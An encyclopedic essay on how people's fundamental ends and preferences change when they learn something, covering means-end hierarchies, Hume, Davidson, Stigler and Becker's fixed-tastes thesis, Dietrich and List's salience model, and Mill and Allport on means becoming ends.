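# How fundamental goals and values change when people learn something new

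## What a fundamental end is, and what it means to revise one

People change what they want throughout their lives. Many of these changes affect only their plans, as when someone hears that a road is closed and takes another road to the same town. Some affect the purposes behind the plans. A person who lived for the company of others stops caring about it, or a student who took a philosophy course to fill her timetable comes to care about philosophy itself. Philosophers, decision theorists and psychologists study such changes under several names, including preference change, value change and the revision of ends. They disagree about how often purposes change, what changes them, and whether a person can have good reasons for such a change or can only undergo it.

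### Ends, goals and the order between them

A fundamental end is something a person wants for its own sake. It is also called a final end, a terminal value, or a fundamental or intrinsic preference. A derived goal is something a person wants because she believes it serves or realises something else she wants. Derived goals can serve other derived goals, in a chain that ends with a fundamental end. This ordering is called the means-end hierarchy.

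Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an everyday example in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). Someone wants chocolate, so she pockets her car keys to drive to the supermarket. Then she hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. She no longer has a reason to want the keys, the car or the trip, so she takes the keys back out of her pocket. She still wants chocolate as much as before, and orders a chocolate pizza. We can identify the fundamental end by asking why she wants each thing. She wants the keys to use the car, and the trip to get the chocolate. If she wants the chocolate for its own sake, it is a fundamental end, though a modest one. If she wants it only for the pleasure of eating it, pleasure is the end and chocolate is a means.

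A want can be fundamental without being overriding. In Yudkowsky's essay, a man wants to give his sister penicillin to save her life, but he would withhold it if her survival somehow caused a black hole to swallow the Earth. He still wants her to live for her own sake, but something else matters more to him. A fundamental end also doesn't have to be worth having, even in the eyes of the person who has it. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (2001) imagines a man with a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint who never thinks that drinking it would be worth doing, even as he gives in. A fundamental end therefore differs from what moral philosophers call intrinsic value, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake". Intrinsic value belongs to the thing,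 whereas a fundamental end is a fact about somebody's mind, so people can want worthless things for their own sake and feel nothing for valuable ones.

### The lottery ticket

Two cases from the philosophical literature on preference change show that new information can affect what people want in very different ways. In one, someone holds a lottery ticket in each hand and offers you your choice. You have no reason to favour either until you learn that the ticket in the left hand is the winner, and then you prefer that one.

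Decision theory describes this change with two numbers. The utility of an outcome measures how much a person wants it. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose that winning has a utility of 100 and losing a utility of 0, and that each ticket has one chance in 100,000 of winning. Taking either ticket then has an expected utility of 0.00001 × 100, or 0.001, so you are indifferent between them. Now you hear that the winning number is 12345, which is the number you saw on the left ticket. You might have misread it, so you put the probability that this ticket wins at 99.999 per cent. The expected utility of taking it rises to 99.999, and that of taking the other falls almost to zero. The utility of winning is still 100, so the news has changed only a derived goal, which is the ticket you want to take.

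A preference is fundamental when no other preference grounds or justifies it, even in combination with your beliefs. One state of mind grounds another when it determines the other without causing it, and the dependence runs only one way. In the ticket case, once you know that the left ticket wins, your preference for winning over losing grounds your preference for the left ticket over the right. It also justifies that preference, since anyone who asked why you wanted the left ticket would accept your preference for winning, together with what you know, as a complete answer. Your preference for winning may itself depend on a further preference, such as one for wealth, and that may depend on another.

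In a mind that works well, the two marks go together, because both depend on what the preferences are about. But one preference can ground another without justifying it. This would happen if a student's taste for one band over another somehow settled her preference for mathematics over sociology, and nothing she believed connected the two. Philosophers count such a case as a local breakdown of rationality.

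An observer also cannot always tell from what people want which of their wants is fundamental. One believer wants to obey God because she wants to do good and thinks that God commands the good. Another wants to do good because he wants to obey God and thinks that God commands it. Her fundamental end is doing good and his is obeying God, so if both lost their faith, only she would keep her fundamental end. A person can also want something both for its own sake and for a further reason. For example, a citizen may prefer democracy to dictatorship for its own sake and also because she thinks democracies are less corrupt. Evidence that democracies are just as corrupt would remove the second reason, but she would still prefer democracy for its own sake.

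People like almost anything only in certain circumstances, which shows that their preferences would change if circumstances did. A sceptic who denies that any preferences are fundamental has to go further and claim that every preference rests on another. The chain of preferences then either never ends or runs in a circle. A finite mind has no room for an endless stock of preferences. A circle is possible, but it looks like poor justification: a philosopher who prefers philosophy to finance because she prefers thought to money cannot very well add that she prefers thought to money because she prefers philosophy to finance. Philosophers who think that attitudes can support one another mutually will resist this objection to circles, and the argument does not force them to accept it. They can still distinguish a change that begins among a person's wants from one that begins among her beliefs,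 and much of what follows could be put in those terms.

### The letter

Fundamental preference change occurs when a person gains, loses or revises at least one fundamental preference. Such a change counts as fundamental whether or not information triggered it. A change is derived only if the information shows that something serves, or fails to serve, a thing the person already wants, as the winning number did.

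Learning something can cause a person to lose a fundamental end without giving him a reason to give it up. Suppose an outgoing man who has always loved parties reads in a letter that someone he loved has died, and afterwards he no longer cares for company. He did not learn from the letter that his friends were false or that parties were dull, and he had not been going to parties as a means to something that the death put out of reach. If he had instead read that an infection was spreading among the guests, he would have stayed at home for the sake of his health but still loved company.

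The man in this case may still want company, with grief merely keeping him from seeking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a woman who craves a mango but has none in the house and is unwilling to go out shopping, yet still wants one. On the most widely held theory in that entry, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about, and a person can have a disposition without acting on it. An empty diary is therefore weak evidence that the man has lost this end. The example needs the stronger assumption that he no longer wants company, which is often hard to establish with real people.

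The other doubt is about what the man originally wanted. Perhaps he loved parties for the sake of the person who died. If so, his interest in them was a derived goal, like the trip to the supermarket, and collapsed in the same way. This could be true of any given person, so it is useful to look for such a hidden end before concluding that a fundamental one has changed. Some economists go much further and treat every apparent change of taste as a change of belief, a claim that belongs in the next section, on how facts change goals. They need an argument for extending this explanation from some cases to all, and in the case of the letter they would have to invent the hidden end.

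### What sets a change off

People change what they want because they discover facts, reflect on their own values, or come under outside influence. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff (2022) discuss models of all three in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, though they sort them somewhat differently.

In their example of a discovered fact, a woman prefers toothpaste with fluoride because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing this, she may well drop the preference. Here the fact affects her preference through the hierarchy, but the letter shows that a discovered fact can also work in another way.

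In reflection, a person examines whether the things they already want are consistent. A smoker may wish he did not prefer smoking, and this conflict between his preference and his wish about it can lead him to try to change. Sometimes the conflict is only in how a person ranks things. Suppose someone ranks three mustards A, B, C from best to worst, then grows tired of A and comes to prefer C to it. This does not settle where B belongs, since C, A, B and C, B, A are both consistent rankings. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff use the example to show that a new preference does not fix the rest of the ordering unless one also specifies what moves and what stays. When preferences conflict, consistency requires a person to change something, but it often does not determine what to change.

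An outside influence is anything that shapes what a person wants without passing through her judgement of the facts or of her own values. The encyclopedia entry surveys research on imitation, parental influence and habit formation. It also covers bodily influences. Feeding behaviour varies with blood sugar and sexual behaviour with hormones, though people can often resist such pressures.

These drivers often work in sequence. The mustard-eater did not reason her way out of liking brand A, but once she stopped liking it, she had to reason about brand B. We can also know what drove a change without knowing whether any reason supported it. One discovered fact supported the preference for the left-hand ticket, but another did not support the loss of a love for company. Parents influence their children by giving them arguments, but also by example and mood. Reflection seems most likely to provide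 support, but someone can reflect for a whole evening and then settle on an answer because he is tired.

### Reasons that are also causes

Many philosophers of the mid-twentieth century would have said that the ticket and the letter differ because a reason changed one preference and a cause changed the other. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, many of them held that a reason for acting could not be a cause. On their view, "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not mean that the decision caused the kneeling. Davidson's paper *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) did more than any other work to end that consensus.

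According to Davidson, a person who does something for a reason must have a pro attitude towards actions of some kind and believe that her action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, urges, principles and tastes. He calls the attitude and belief together the primary reason. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler. Turning on the light and alerting the prowler are two descriptions of the same action, but his reason explains it only under the first. An explanation by reasons therefore depends on how the content of the person's attitudes fits the description of the action.

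Davidson thinks the explanation needs more than this fit, though his opponents could accept all of the above and say the fit is enough. A person can have a reason for an action and perform it without doing it for that reason. For example, a driver approaching a turn knows that he ought to signal and that raising his arm is the way to do it. This gives him a reason to raise his arm, but when he raises it, he may be waving to a friend. Davidson sees no better account of acting because of a reason than that the reason caused the action.

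The conclusion is still the majority view, but the argument for it has been challenged. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, concedes that opponents such as Ginet, Wilson and Sehon have met Davidson's challenge in more than one way, and offers another argument for the same view. Capraru argues that people often do what they have reason to do, which is easy to explain if reasons cause actions but looks like an enormous coincidence if they do not. The inquiry into changing ends needs only a weaker claim than either argument aims to prove, namely that a cause can also be a reason. News of the winning number and news of the death both caused a new preference, so the question about a change of ends is whether it was only caused or also had a reason behind it.

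Davidson's account of actions does not fully apply to fundamental ends, because a primary reason always includes something the person already favours. For a derived goal, this is the higher goal, but a fundamental end by definition has no further preference behind it. Followers of David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, conclude that reason can criticise such ends only for being inconsistent with one another. If they are right, discovering a fact can cause a new fundamental end but can never support one. However, the definition excludes only justification by another preference. It leaves open whether support might come from elsewhere, such as evidence about the thing wanted or a better understanding of what one was after all along.

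The working test for each kind of change is therefore whether the content of what the person learned, or thought through, supports the new end. If it does, and the person changed because of it, the change is a rational revision. If it does not, the learning or thinking merely caused the change. The requirement that the person changed because of it is Davidson's point about the driver. A man may know excellent grounds for caring about the river that runs through his town, but come to care about it only because everybody he admires does. Support need not amount to proof. Davidson at first thought that reasons were related to actions as premises are to a conclusion that follows from them, but he gave this up within a few years because it left no room for people who act against their own best judgement.

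The ticket clearly passes the test, though the preference it supports is a derived one. The letter fails, and would still fail if solitude turned out to suit the man better than parties ever had. Whether an end is good for a person is a separate question from whether anything he learned gave him a reason for it. Some causes resemble reasons so closely that this test cannot distinguish them. The discussion of causes that change values without giving a reason includes harder tests for these cases.

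## How new facts change goals while the ends stay fixed

The simplest account of how knowledge changes what people want is that it corrects their mistakes. David Hume gave the classic version in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He used "passion" for both desires and emotions, and he thought a passion could be unreasonable in only two ways. Sometimes it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, as when a child fears a wolf behind the door that isn't there. Sometimes a person chooses means that will not achieve her end, because she is wrong about what causes what. In both cases, Hume writes, "it is not the passion, properly speaking, which is unreasonable, but the judgment", by which he means the false belief.

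Hume expects a want that rests on a mistake to disappear as soon as the person discovers the mistake. Someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent stops longing for it when a friend convinces him that it doesn't, though he would still enjoy a fruit that did. Someone who wants to do something only because she thinks it will bring about some good becomes indifferent to doing it once she learns that it won't, though she would still welcome the good. New facts therefore change derived goals but leave fundamental ends as they were. Hume accepts that this puts even monstrous ends beyond rational criticism. On his view, a man who would rather let the whole world perish than scratch his finger has made no error, provided he has his facts right.

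Rational choice theory, the branch of economics and philosophy that studies how people should act given what they want and believe, separates belief from desire as Hume did, but has a stricter standard of rationality. Economists usually call someone rational if her preferences are consistent and her beliefs respond properly to evidence, whereas Hume thought that a person could prefer what she admits to be her lesser good without going against reason. Dietrich and List (2010) point out in *Where do preferences come from?* that some scholars conclude Hume's notion of rationality was less demanding than the modern one. But neither Hume nor the economists criticise the content of a person's ends.

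### A choice before and after a discovery

A formula for expected utility, the measure applied earlier to the lottery tickets, makes this picture exact. If P(s) is the probability that a person gives to a state of the world s, and U(a, s) is the utility she attaches to doing act a in that state, then

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

where the sum runs over all the states she considers possible. She prefers the act with the highest total. Her ends are in the U terms, and a discovery changes only the P terms.

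Lang and van der Torre, in *From Belief Change to Preference Change*, describe a diner who wants to eat the sushi on a plate until he learns that it contains old fish. He likes eating fresh sushi best and eating old sushi least, and going without comes in between, whatever the state of the fish. Suppose that eating fresh sushi has a utility of 10, eating old sushi −30 and going without 0, and that he begins 90 per cent sure that the fish is fresh. Then

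EU(eat) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) = 6

EU(go without) = 0

so he wants to eat. Now a kitchen hand tells him that the fish is old. The diner thinks there is a probability of 0.81 that the man would say this if it were true, and only 0.01 if it were false. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that the fish is old:

(0.1 × 0.81) / (0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.081 / 0.09 = 0.9

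The expected utility of eating the sushi is now 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−30), or −26, and the expected utility of not eating it is still 0. The diner now wants not to eat the sushi, though none of the three utilities has changed.

Weaker news could have had the same effect. If p is the probability that the fish is fresh, eating has an expected utility of 10p − 30(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.75. A suspicious smell that lowered the diner's confidence from 90 per cent to 70 would also have put him off, but a fall from 99 per cent to 80 would have made no difference. People who watch only his behaviour could therefore mistake a modest change of belief for a sudden change of taste, and miss another change of belief altogether. Following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, *Supposition and Choice* calls a change in expected value doxastic if it comes from the probabilities and valuational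 if it comes from the underlying values.

Lang and van der Torre analyse the case without numbers. They rank the possible situations by how plausible the diner finds them and, separately, by how much he likes them. On one of the readings they consider, he prefers eating to not eating if, of the most plausible situation in which he eats and the most plausible one in which he doesn't, he likes the first more. At first the fish is fresh in the most plausible situations, but after the news it is old in them. The news changes the plausibility ranking but not how much he likes each situation.

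This method and expected utility can give different results when someone learns what they already expected. For example, a diner might be only 70 per cent sure that the fish is fresh. The chance that it is fresh adds 7 to the expected utility of eating, and the chance that it isn't subtracts 9, so the total is −2 and she declines. Then she hears that the fish is fresh, and she eats. If she had considered only the most plausible situations, she would have wanted to eat from the start. Lang and van der Torre work out conditions under which someone who learns what he already took to be normal keeps his old preferences. Expected utility has no such rule, because it also counts unlikely outcomes.

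Lang and van der Torre think that whether the diner's preference has changed depends on how finely one describes the situations. If the descriptions include the state of the fish, his ranking of them stays the same, but if they mention only whether he eats, he has reversed it. They also discuss a harder case, borrowed from another logician. Alice is looking for a flat and cares more about price than quality, until she wins ten million dollars in a lottery and quality becomes most important to her. One can model this as a change in Alice's world or in her tastes, depending on whether one counts Alice herself as part of the world.

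### The claim that tastes do not change

Most economists would say that Alice's tastes haven't changed. She always wanted both a good flat and the other things money buys, and now that she is rich, she can have the flat without giving up much else. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, try to explain all apparent changes of taste in this way. The title is a Latin proverb, "there is no disputing about tastes", which people usually take to mean that argument has to stop when it reaches a difference in taste. Stigler and Becker instead compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. An economist who seems to have found a change of taste should therefore keep looking for a change in prices or incomes. They offer this as a hypothesis about widespread or persistent behaviour and concede that nobody can prove it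 directly. They think economists should adopt it if it produces more useful explanations than the assumption that tastes differ or change.

People usually come to love Mozart without noticing a fall in the price of concert tickets, so Stigler and Becker need a wider notion of price to explain the change. In their theory, people ultimately want "commodities" rather than the goods they buy, and they produce these commodities from goods, time and skill. A listener, for example, uses an evening and a trained ear to produce music appreciation. The shadow price of a commodity is what a person must give up to produce another unit of it. Listening to music trains the ear, so each hour yields more appreciation than the last and the shadow price falls. This leads the listener to consume more appreciation, although his desire for it relative to everything else has not changed since his first concert.

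Stigler and Becker explain heroin addiction by reversing this process. The commodity is euphoria, and each use of the drug reduces the user's capacity to produce euphoria later. Suppose a man takes one dose a day, which at first yields 10 units of euphoria. Some months later a dose yields only 5 units, so each unit costs him twice as much. If he were willing to cut back to 4 units, he would take less heroin than before. If he will go no lower than 8, he needs 1.6 doses, so he takes more heroin and gets less euphoria, although his underlying taste for euphoria has not changed. Economists call demand inelastic when it responds only weakly to price. On this account, inelastic demand explains the addiction, whereas people commonly suppose that addiction makes the demand for heroin inelastic.

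Stigler and Becker propose that even fashion, where tastes look especially fickle, serves a constant desire for one commodity, social distinction, which people gain by being early to adopt what others will soon approve. A jacket that delighted people ten years ago may now embarrass them, though they see nothing new in it, because a jacket stops supplying distinction once everybody has one. Distinction is also scarce, so when some people gain it from a new style, others lose it and have to buy the style merely to keep up. Fashion should therefore concentrate on things that other people can see and that wear out fairly soon, which explains why there are fashions in clothes but none in car pistons, and more fashion in furniture than in houses.

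Beliefs matter most in the account of advertising. A person who doesn't know that certain berries contain vitamin C will not eat them to prevent scurvy. An advertisement that convinces her, truly or falsely, that a product will give her more of what she wants has the same effect as a lower price. This is Hume's case of a belief about means. The heroin user is different, because he may have made no mistake and learned nothing new. But for him, as for the diner, the utility of what he finally wants stays fixed, while what he must do to get it changes.

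The assumption that tastes are fixed has persisted. *What to Do about Preference Change?* (Hargreaves Heap, 2024) argues that economics has largely ignored preference change, even though it creates serious problems for explaining behaviour and giving advice.

### What it costs to keep tastes fixed

An economist can nearly always explain away a change of taste by assuming a hidden commodity. Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, objects that the assumptions this requires may be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace, and no better constrained by evidence. Stigler and Becker's explanation of heroin use, for example, assumes a stock of "euphoric capital" that nobody can observe and a sufficiently inelastic demand for euphoria. They explain how an economist could estimate this elasticity from users' responses to price changes, but the functions that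 turn goods into commodities are generally very difficult to determine, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*.

The objection is weaker for fashion. The hypothesis that people want distinction also explains which goods have fashions, and anyone can check it against goods such as pistons and furniture. Someone who said only that tastes had changed would have had no reason to look at which goods have fashions. Stigler and Becker make this point about changes of taste in general, calling them a convenient crutch for economists whose analysis has failed. How ad hoc an explanation is therefore has to be judged case by case, and some apparent changes of taste will turn out to be changes in circumstances.

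The broader claim for fixed tastes, that no other approach has comparable generality and power, is harder to defend. Bradley distinguishes three models by what they allow to change. In the narrowest, only the person's information changes. The next also allows changes in her prior beliefs, the beliefs she brings to the evidence. In the widest, her fundamental desires can change too. The widest model can describe everything the narrower ones describe by keeping those desires constant, so a model with fixed tastes cannot be more general. The best argument for fixed tastes is that they are simpler, but the approach becomes less simple with every commodity an economist has to add.

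A defender of fixed tastes can also split the options into finer ones. "Eating the sushi" becomes "eating fresh sushi" and "eating old sushi", and the diner changes his mind because he discovers which of these he would be doing. Dietrich and List doubt that finer descriptions can turn every change of preference into a discovery. Under Bayes's rule, no evidence can raise a probability of zero, so the person must already have given some probability to every outcome that later turns out to matter, and could never have been unaware of one. Learning also tends to rule out possibilities for good, so it can't easily explain why someone switches back and forth between two preferences as her surroundings change.

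Dietrich and List add the case of a man fighting alcoholism who stays out of a bar because he predicts that he would want wine once inside. His caution is difficult to explain if he expects only to gain information there, because someone with fixed ends expects to choose at least as well when he knows more. He would have no reason to avoid finding out how good the wine was. The man stays away because he expects his preferences to be different in the bar, and he doesn't want to act on them. A defender of fixed tastes could reply that he has always disliked the struggle of refusing a drink and stays away to avoid it. This may well be true of some drinkers, but it adds "refusing wine with difficulty" to the outcomes the man has been ranking all along, and other cases will add more. They conclude that such a theory keeps its account of tastes simple only by giving people implausibly complicated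 minds.

Some influences also have known causal paths to the preferences themselves. Heroin interferes with the nervous system. If preferences are mental states that the nervous system realises, it would be surprising if prolonged use left all the fundamental ones unchanged. The same is true of brain damage and lack of sleep. Such influences also occur in healthy people, as when children's brains mature or pregnancy brings large bodily changes. Anyone who thinks that fundamental preferences never change has to explain why none of these influences changes them, and Stigler and Becker don't explain this.

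This will not persuade economists who use the word "preference" only as shorthand for a pattern of choices, because they don't claim to describe mental states. Evidence that a drug acts on the brain also doesn't establish which of the user's wants it has changed. A nervous system that produces less euphoria from each dose would fit Stigler and Becker's account rather well. But their hypothesis was about what is useful for economists to assume, and an assumption can help predict what people buy even if it misdescribes their minds. The causal evidence makes it hard to believe that everybody's fundamental ends stay fixed for life.

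### Preferences that nothing learned would change

The economist Ken Binmore calls a preference intrinsic if nothing the person could learn would change it. He also proposes the Aesop principle, which is that what people want, what they believe and what they think they can get should all be independent of one another. The name presumably refers to the fable of the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour.

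In a 2017 book, Richard Bradley doubts that anyone has intrinsic preferences in this sense. People want to be rich, attractive and healthy in many circumstances, but they would not want to be if it made others envious enough to try to kill them, or if it required great suffering. He thinks even a preference for chocolate ice cream over strawberry depends on beliefs, since someone who learned that the chocolate would make her ill would choose the strawberry.

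Binmore could answer that these examples describe the outcomes too loosely. "Being rich" covers both being rich and safe and being rich and murdered, and a person may always have ranked the first far above the second. When she learns about the envy, she finds out which of the two she is facing, much as the diner finds out about the fish. If we described each outcome in full, she would have no facts about it left to learn. Intrinsic preferences would then be between complete outcomes, but nobody can hold more than a few of those in mind, which was Dietrich and List's complaint about fine descriptions.

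Describing outcomes completely would not fully protect these preferences either. The letter ended a man's love of company without telling him anything about parties, and it could have done the same to a man who had ranked every outcome in complete detail. Binmore's definition does not count a preference as fundamental if a person would lose it on learning something, whether what she learned counted against the preference or merely upset her. But a preference can be fundamental without being so resistant to news, and the man's love of company could have been fundamental until he read the letter. So people may have fundamental ends even if Bradley is right that any preference could be lost to some possible news.

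### When different features come to matter

Dietrich and List offer a model in which a person's preferences change without her learning anything about the options. Every option has many properties, but only some of them, the "motivationally salient" ones, motivate her at any given time. After an attack of gallstones, for example, a man may start choosing food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it is rich, even if he always knew which dishes were healthy.

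The model has two parts. One is the set of properties that are salient to the person at the time, which Dietrich and List call her motivational state and label M. The other is a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties. She likes option x at least as much as option y when the salient properties of x, taken together, rank at least as high as those of y. In symbols, with ≥ for the weighing relation,

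x ≽ y in state M if and only if {properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}

The motivational state can vary from one situation to the next, while the weighing relation stays fixed.

In their example, someone is choosing among four cakes, and only sweetness and healthiness can motivate her. Her weighing relation ranks the combination of the two highest, then healthiness alone, then sweetness alone, then neither. This one ranking gives her a different order of preference in each motivational state. In the table, "plain" means not sweet, > means she prefers the cake on the left, and = means she is indifferent.

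| What motivates her | How she ranks the cakes |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and healthiness | sweet healthy > plain healthy > sweet unhealthy > plain unhealthy |
| Sweetness only | sweet healthy = sweet unhealthy > plain healthy = plain unhealthy |
| Healthiness only | sweet healthy = plain healthy > sweet unhealthy = plain unhealthy |
| Neither | all four equal |

She prefers a plain healthy cake to a sweet unhealthy one when both healthiness and sweetness motivate her, but prefers the sweet one when only sweetness does, even though her beliefs about the cakes are the same. Her preference can also switch back and forth each time her surroundings change what she notices, as the man outside the bar expects his to do.

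Dietrich and List argue that the model, though it may seem flexible enough to fit any behaviour, makes testable predictions once one adds a hypothesis about which properties can be salient, which situations make them salient, or how the person weighs them. For instance, if at most three properties can motivate someone at once, she can sort the options into at most eight levels of preference, because each option either has or lacks each property, which allows only 2 × 2 × 2 combinations.

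Dietrich and List think this model can be read in two ways, and that psychology may have to decide between them. On one reading, it describes a change in fundamental ends. On the other, the fundamental end is one level up, in the fixed weighing of properties, which can be treated as a stable preference that ranks options as the person perceives them. For example, someone who can't tell a caffè latte from a flat white is indifferent between the two, but may come to prefer one when she learns to notice the difference. On the second reading, her preferences among the actual drinks derive from the weighing together with her perception, as the diner's wish to eat derived from his tastes together with his beliefs.

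Part of the answer depends on what the weighing relation is. It may consist of judgements that some combinations of properties are better than others. A person could then justify choosing the plain healthy cake by citing such a judgement, and her preference for that cake would be derived. But the relation may only be a disposition to prefer certain options when certain properties are salient. She would justify her choice by saying that the cake is healthy. She wouldn't cite her disposition to prefer healthy cakes when healthiness motivates her, and citing it wouldn't justify the choice. Such a disposition therefore doesn't seem to be a further end from which she derives the others.

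Dietrich and List leave open what it means for a property to become salient, though they mention attention, understanding, emotional response and simple awareness as possible explanations. It also matters which explanation is right, and the difference shows in their example of two players who must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives 2, and if both defect, each receives 1. If only one defects, that player receives 3 and the other nothing. Both players rank outcomes by adding up the payoffs that motivate them. A player motivated only by his own payoff will defect, since he gets 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if she defects. If her payoff begins to motivate him as well, he will cooperate, since their total is then 4 instead of 3 if she cooperates and 3 instead of 2 if she defects.

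His weighing relation is the same before and after. If that relation contains his fundamental ends, he has gone from caring only about himself to caring equally about somebody else without changing any fundamental end. We might accept this if he were a thoughtless man who had always cared about other people's welfare but overlooked how his choices affected it. It is much less plausible if he knew exactly what the other player would lose and was unmoved. Her payoff becoming salient to him means that he has begun to care about it, and it is natural to count this as a new end.

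Even the thoughtless man's change differs from the diner's. The diner replaces a false belief about the fish with a true one that the evidence supports. Someone who begins to attend to a property need not have held any false belief about it, and in that case neither of his preferences would be unreasonable by Hume's test. Dietrich and List allow another kind of criticism, which compares the properties that motivate a person with those that ought to. But this requires a standard for what ought to motivate people, and their model is compatible with many different standards.

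A fixed weighing cannot produce some changes. Suppose a woman dislikes sweetness, so her weighing relation ranks sweetness alone below having neither property. Sweetness counts against a cake when it is salient to her and makes no difference when it isn't. No shift in what she notices will make her want one of two otherwise identical cakes because it is sweet. If she acquires a sweet tooth in middle age, her weighing of properties must itself have changed, and Dietrich and List do not describe how that could happen. No principle of rationality seems to forbid such a change, and a claim that a law of psychology forbids it would need strong evidence.

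## How means become ends, and why someone might choose to have a new end

The woman who wanted chocolate gave up her drive once it became pointless, but people often go on wanting things that are no longer useful to them. A man who saved because he was poor may keep saving when he is rich, and get more pleasure from his bank balance than from anything he could buy with it.

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill thought that many of the strongest human desires begin as desires for a means to something else. He says money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and people want it only for what it will buy. Because it helps them get so many of the things they want, they come to associate it with those satisfactions. Eventually they enjoy simply having money and are unhappy without it. A miser's desire to own money can then grow even while he loses interest in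 what it could buy. Mill explains the love of power and fame in the same way, though he thinks these also give some pleasure in themselves from the start.

The psychologist Gordon Allport used the term "functional autonomy" for a motive that persists after the motive it grew out of has gone. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), he describes a man who went to sea to earn a living and is now a wealthy banker, but still craves the sea. He also describes a student who takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and ends up absorbed in the subject for life. Allport was arguing against psychologists such as Freud, who traced all adult motives to a few basic instincts. He agreed that adult motives grow out of earlier ones, but argued that they no longer depend on them, just as a tree no longer depends on the seed it came from.

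Allport draws on the psychologist Robert Woodworth to explain the mechanism. To reach a goal, a person has to learn a series of preparatory activities, each leading to the next. At first she does them only to reach the goal. With practice, she begins to want to do them for their own sake, even when the original goal plays no part.

Much of Allport's evidence shows only that behaviour can outlast its cause. Rats that learned a habit when hungry often performed it when full. A month after an experimenter irritated some rats' ears, the rats were still cleaning them unusually often, though a microscope showed no irritation. Factory workers who sped up for a bonus kept up the pace after the bonus ended. These could all be habits, which Mill distinguishes from desires. He points out that people sometimes do out of habit what they no longer want to do, or would even rather not do. A habit of saving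 money is therefore weaker evidence of a new end than a longing for the sea in someone who has not sailed for years.

The ex-sailor is a better example, but he too may have a hidden end. Perhaps he always wanted solitude and found it at sea, or perhaps, as Stigler and Becker would suggest, his years on ships made him better at enjoying them. A hidden end is harder to find in Allport's example of a mother who at first looks after an unwanted child because she fears the neighbours and the law and hopes for support in old age. The child grows up to be a criminal who costs her money, and the neighbours now criticise her for indulging him, but she still stands by him, which none of her original motives would lead her to do. Allport offers the case as a familiar type, without studying any particular mother, so it makes the process plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

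### Whether anything justifies the last step

At first the miser had a good reason to want money, because it bought the comfort he wanted. But this reason supports wanting money only as something to spend. When he begins to want money that he will never spend, nothing he has learned about it supports the change. Association has caused a new end without giving him a reason for it. Mill says much the same about habit, whose results carry "no presumption of being intrinsically good".

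The miser could reply that owning money now makes him happy. This may be a reason for him to keep his money, and for others to leave him alone, but he has that reason only because his desires have already changed, and any other obsession would have given him an equally good one.

Mill's way of putting the point led to a well-known objection. He believed that people want nothing for its own sake except happiness, which he defined as pleasure and the absence of pain, so he said that the miser wants money as a part of his happiness. In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore asked how coins could be part of a feeling. Mill might answer that he meant the miser's pleasure in owning the coins. But if the miser wants the coins only for this pleasure, they are still a means, and if he wants the coins themselves, he has an end other than happiness. Mill's description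 of the miser fits the second reading better, and Mill could accept that reading by giving up the claim that happiness is the only end.

Mill thinks people come to love virtue by the same process. A person first does right because it brings pleasure or protects her from pain, and later wants to do right for its own sake. Mill wants this to happen as often as possible, because other people can rely on someone who loves virtue for itself to do right even when she gains nothing by it. The love of money or power, by contrast, often leads people to harm those around them, so he approves of it only up to the point where it does more harm than good.

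This new kind of reason supports having an end because having it produces good results, but it doesn't show that what the end aims at is worth wanting apart from those results. A parent could use the same reason when deciding how to raise a child, as could an adult deciding what sort of person to become.

### Wanting something for itself and for its uses

The citizen mentioned earlier values democracy both for itself and because she thinks it curbs corruption. If she learns that it doesn't, she may seem to lose interest in it altogether.

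Suppose she is voting on whether to give an elected assembly control of a budget that officials now run. She values democratic control at 6 for its own sake and curbing corruption at 5, while the delays the reform would cause count for 8 against it. If she is 80 per cent sure that democratic control curbs corruption, the reform's benefits are worth 6 + 0.8 × 5 = 10, and she votes for it. If new evidence lowers her confidence to 10 per cent, the benefits are worth 6 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.5, and she votes against it. She still cares about democracy as much as before and has only changed her belief about what it does, though an observer might conclude that she had stopped caring about it.

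Real people don't know these numbers, and a person who has always had both reasons may never have had to ask how much each one mattered. She can learn something about this if she discovers that democracy doesn't make government cleaner. If she then no longer cares about democracy at all, it was probably only a means for her. If she still cares, she has an end that doesn't depend on her old belief, although it may have begun as a means to cleaner government. Her discovery that the belief was false doesn't show that this end is a mistake.

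Wanting something for itself can also make it more useful. The American philosopher John Dewey argues in *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education*, that pupils should at some point enjoy even arithmetic for its own sake, because those who never do will use it less well later. Schmidtz, in *Choosing Ends*, mentions that someone might be healthier if he ate broccoli for the taste than if he ate it for his health. If he later learned that broccoli did nothing for his health, he would lose his reason for cultivating the taste, but he would still like broccoli.

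### Judging ends by what they cost

Dewey thought that people can reason about their ends as well as their means. According to McDonald, Dewey held that we need to evaluate our desires only when something is missing or under threat, and that we then have to choose between ends as well as means. Dewey called such an end an "end-in-view", which is roughly a plan for fixing the problem. We can ask whether the plan would work, what we would have to give up for it, and what else it would bring about.

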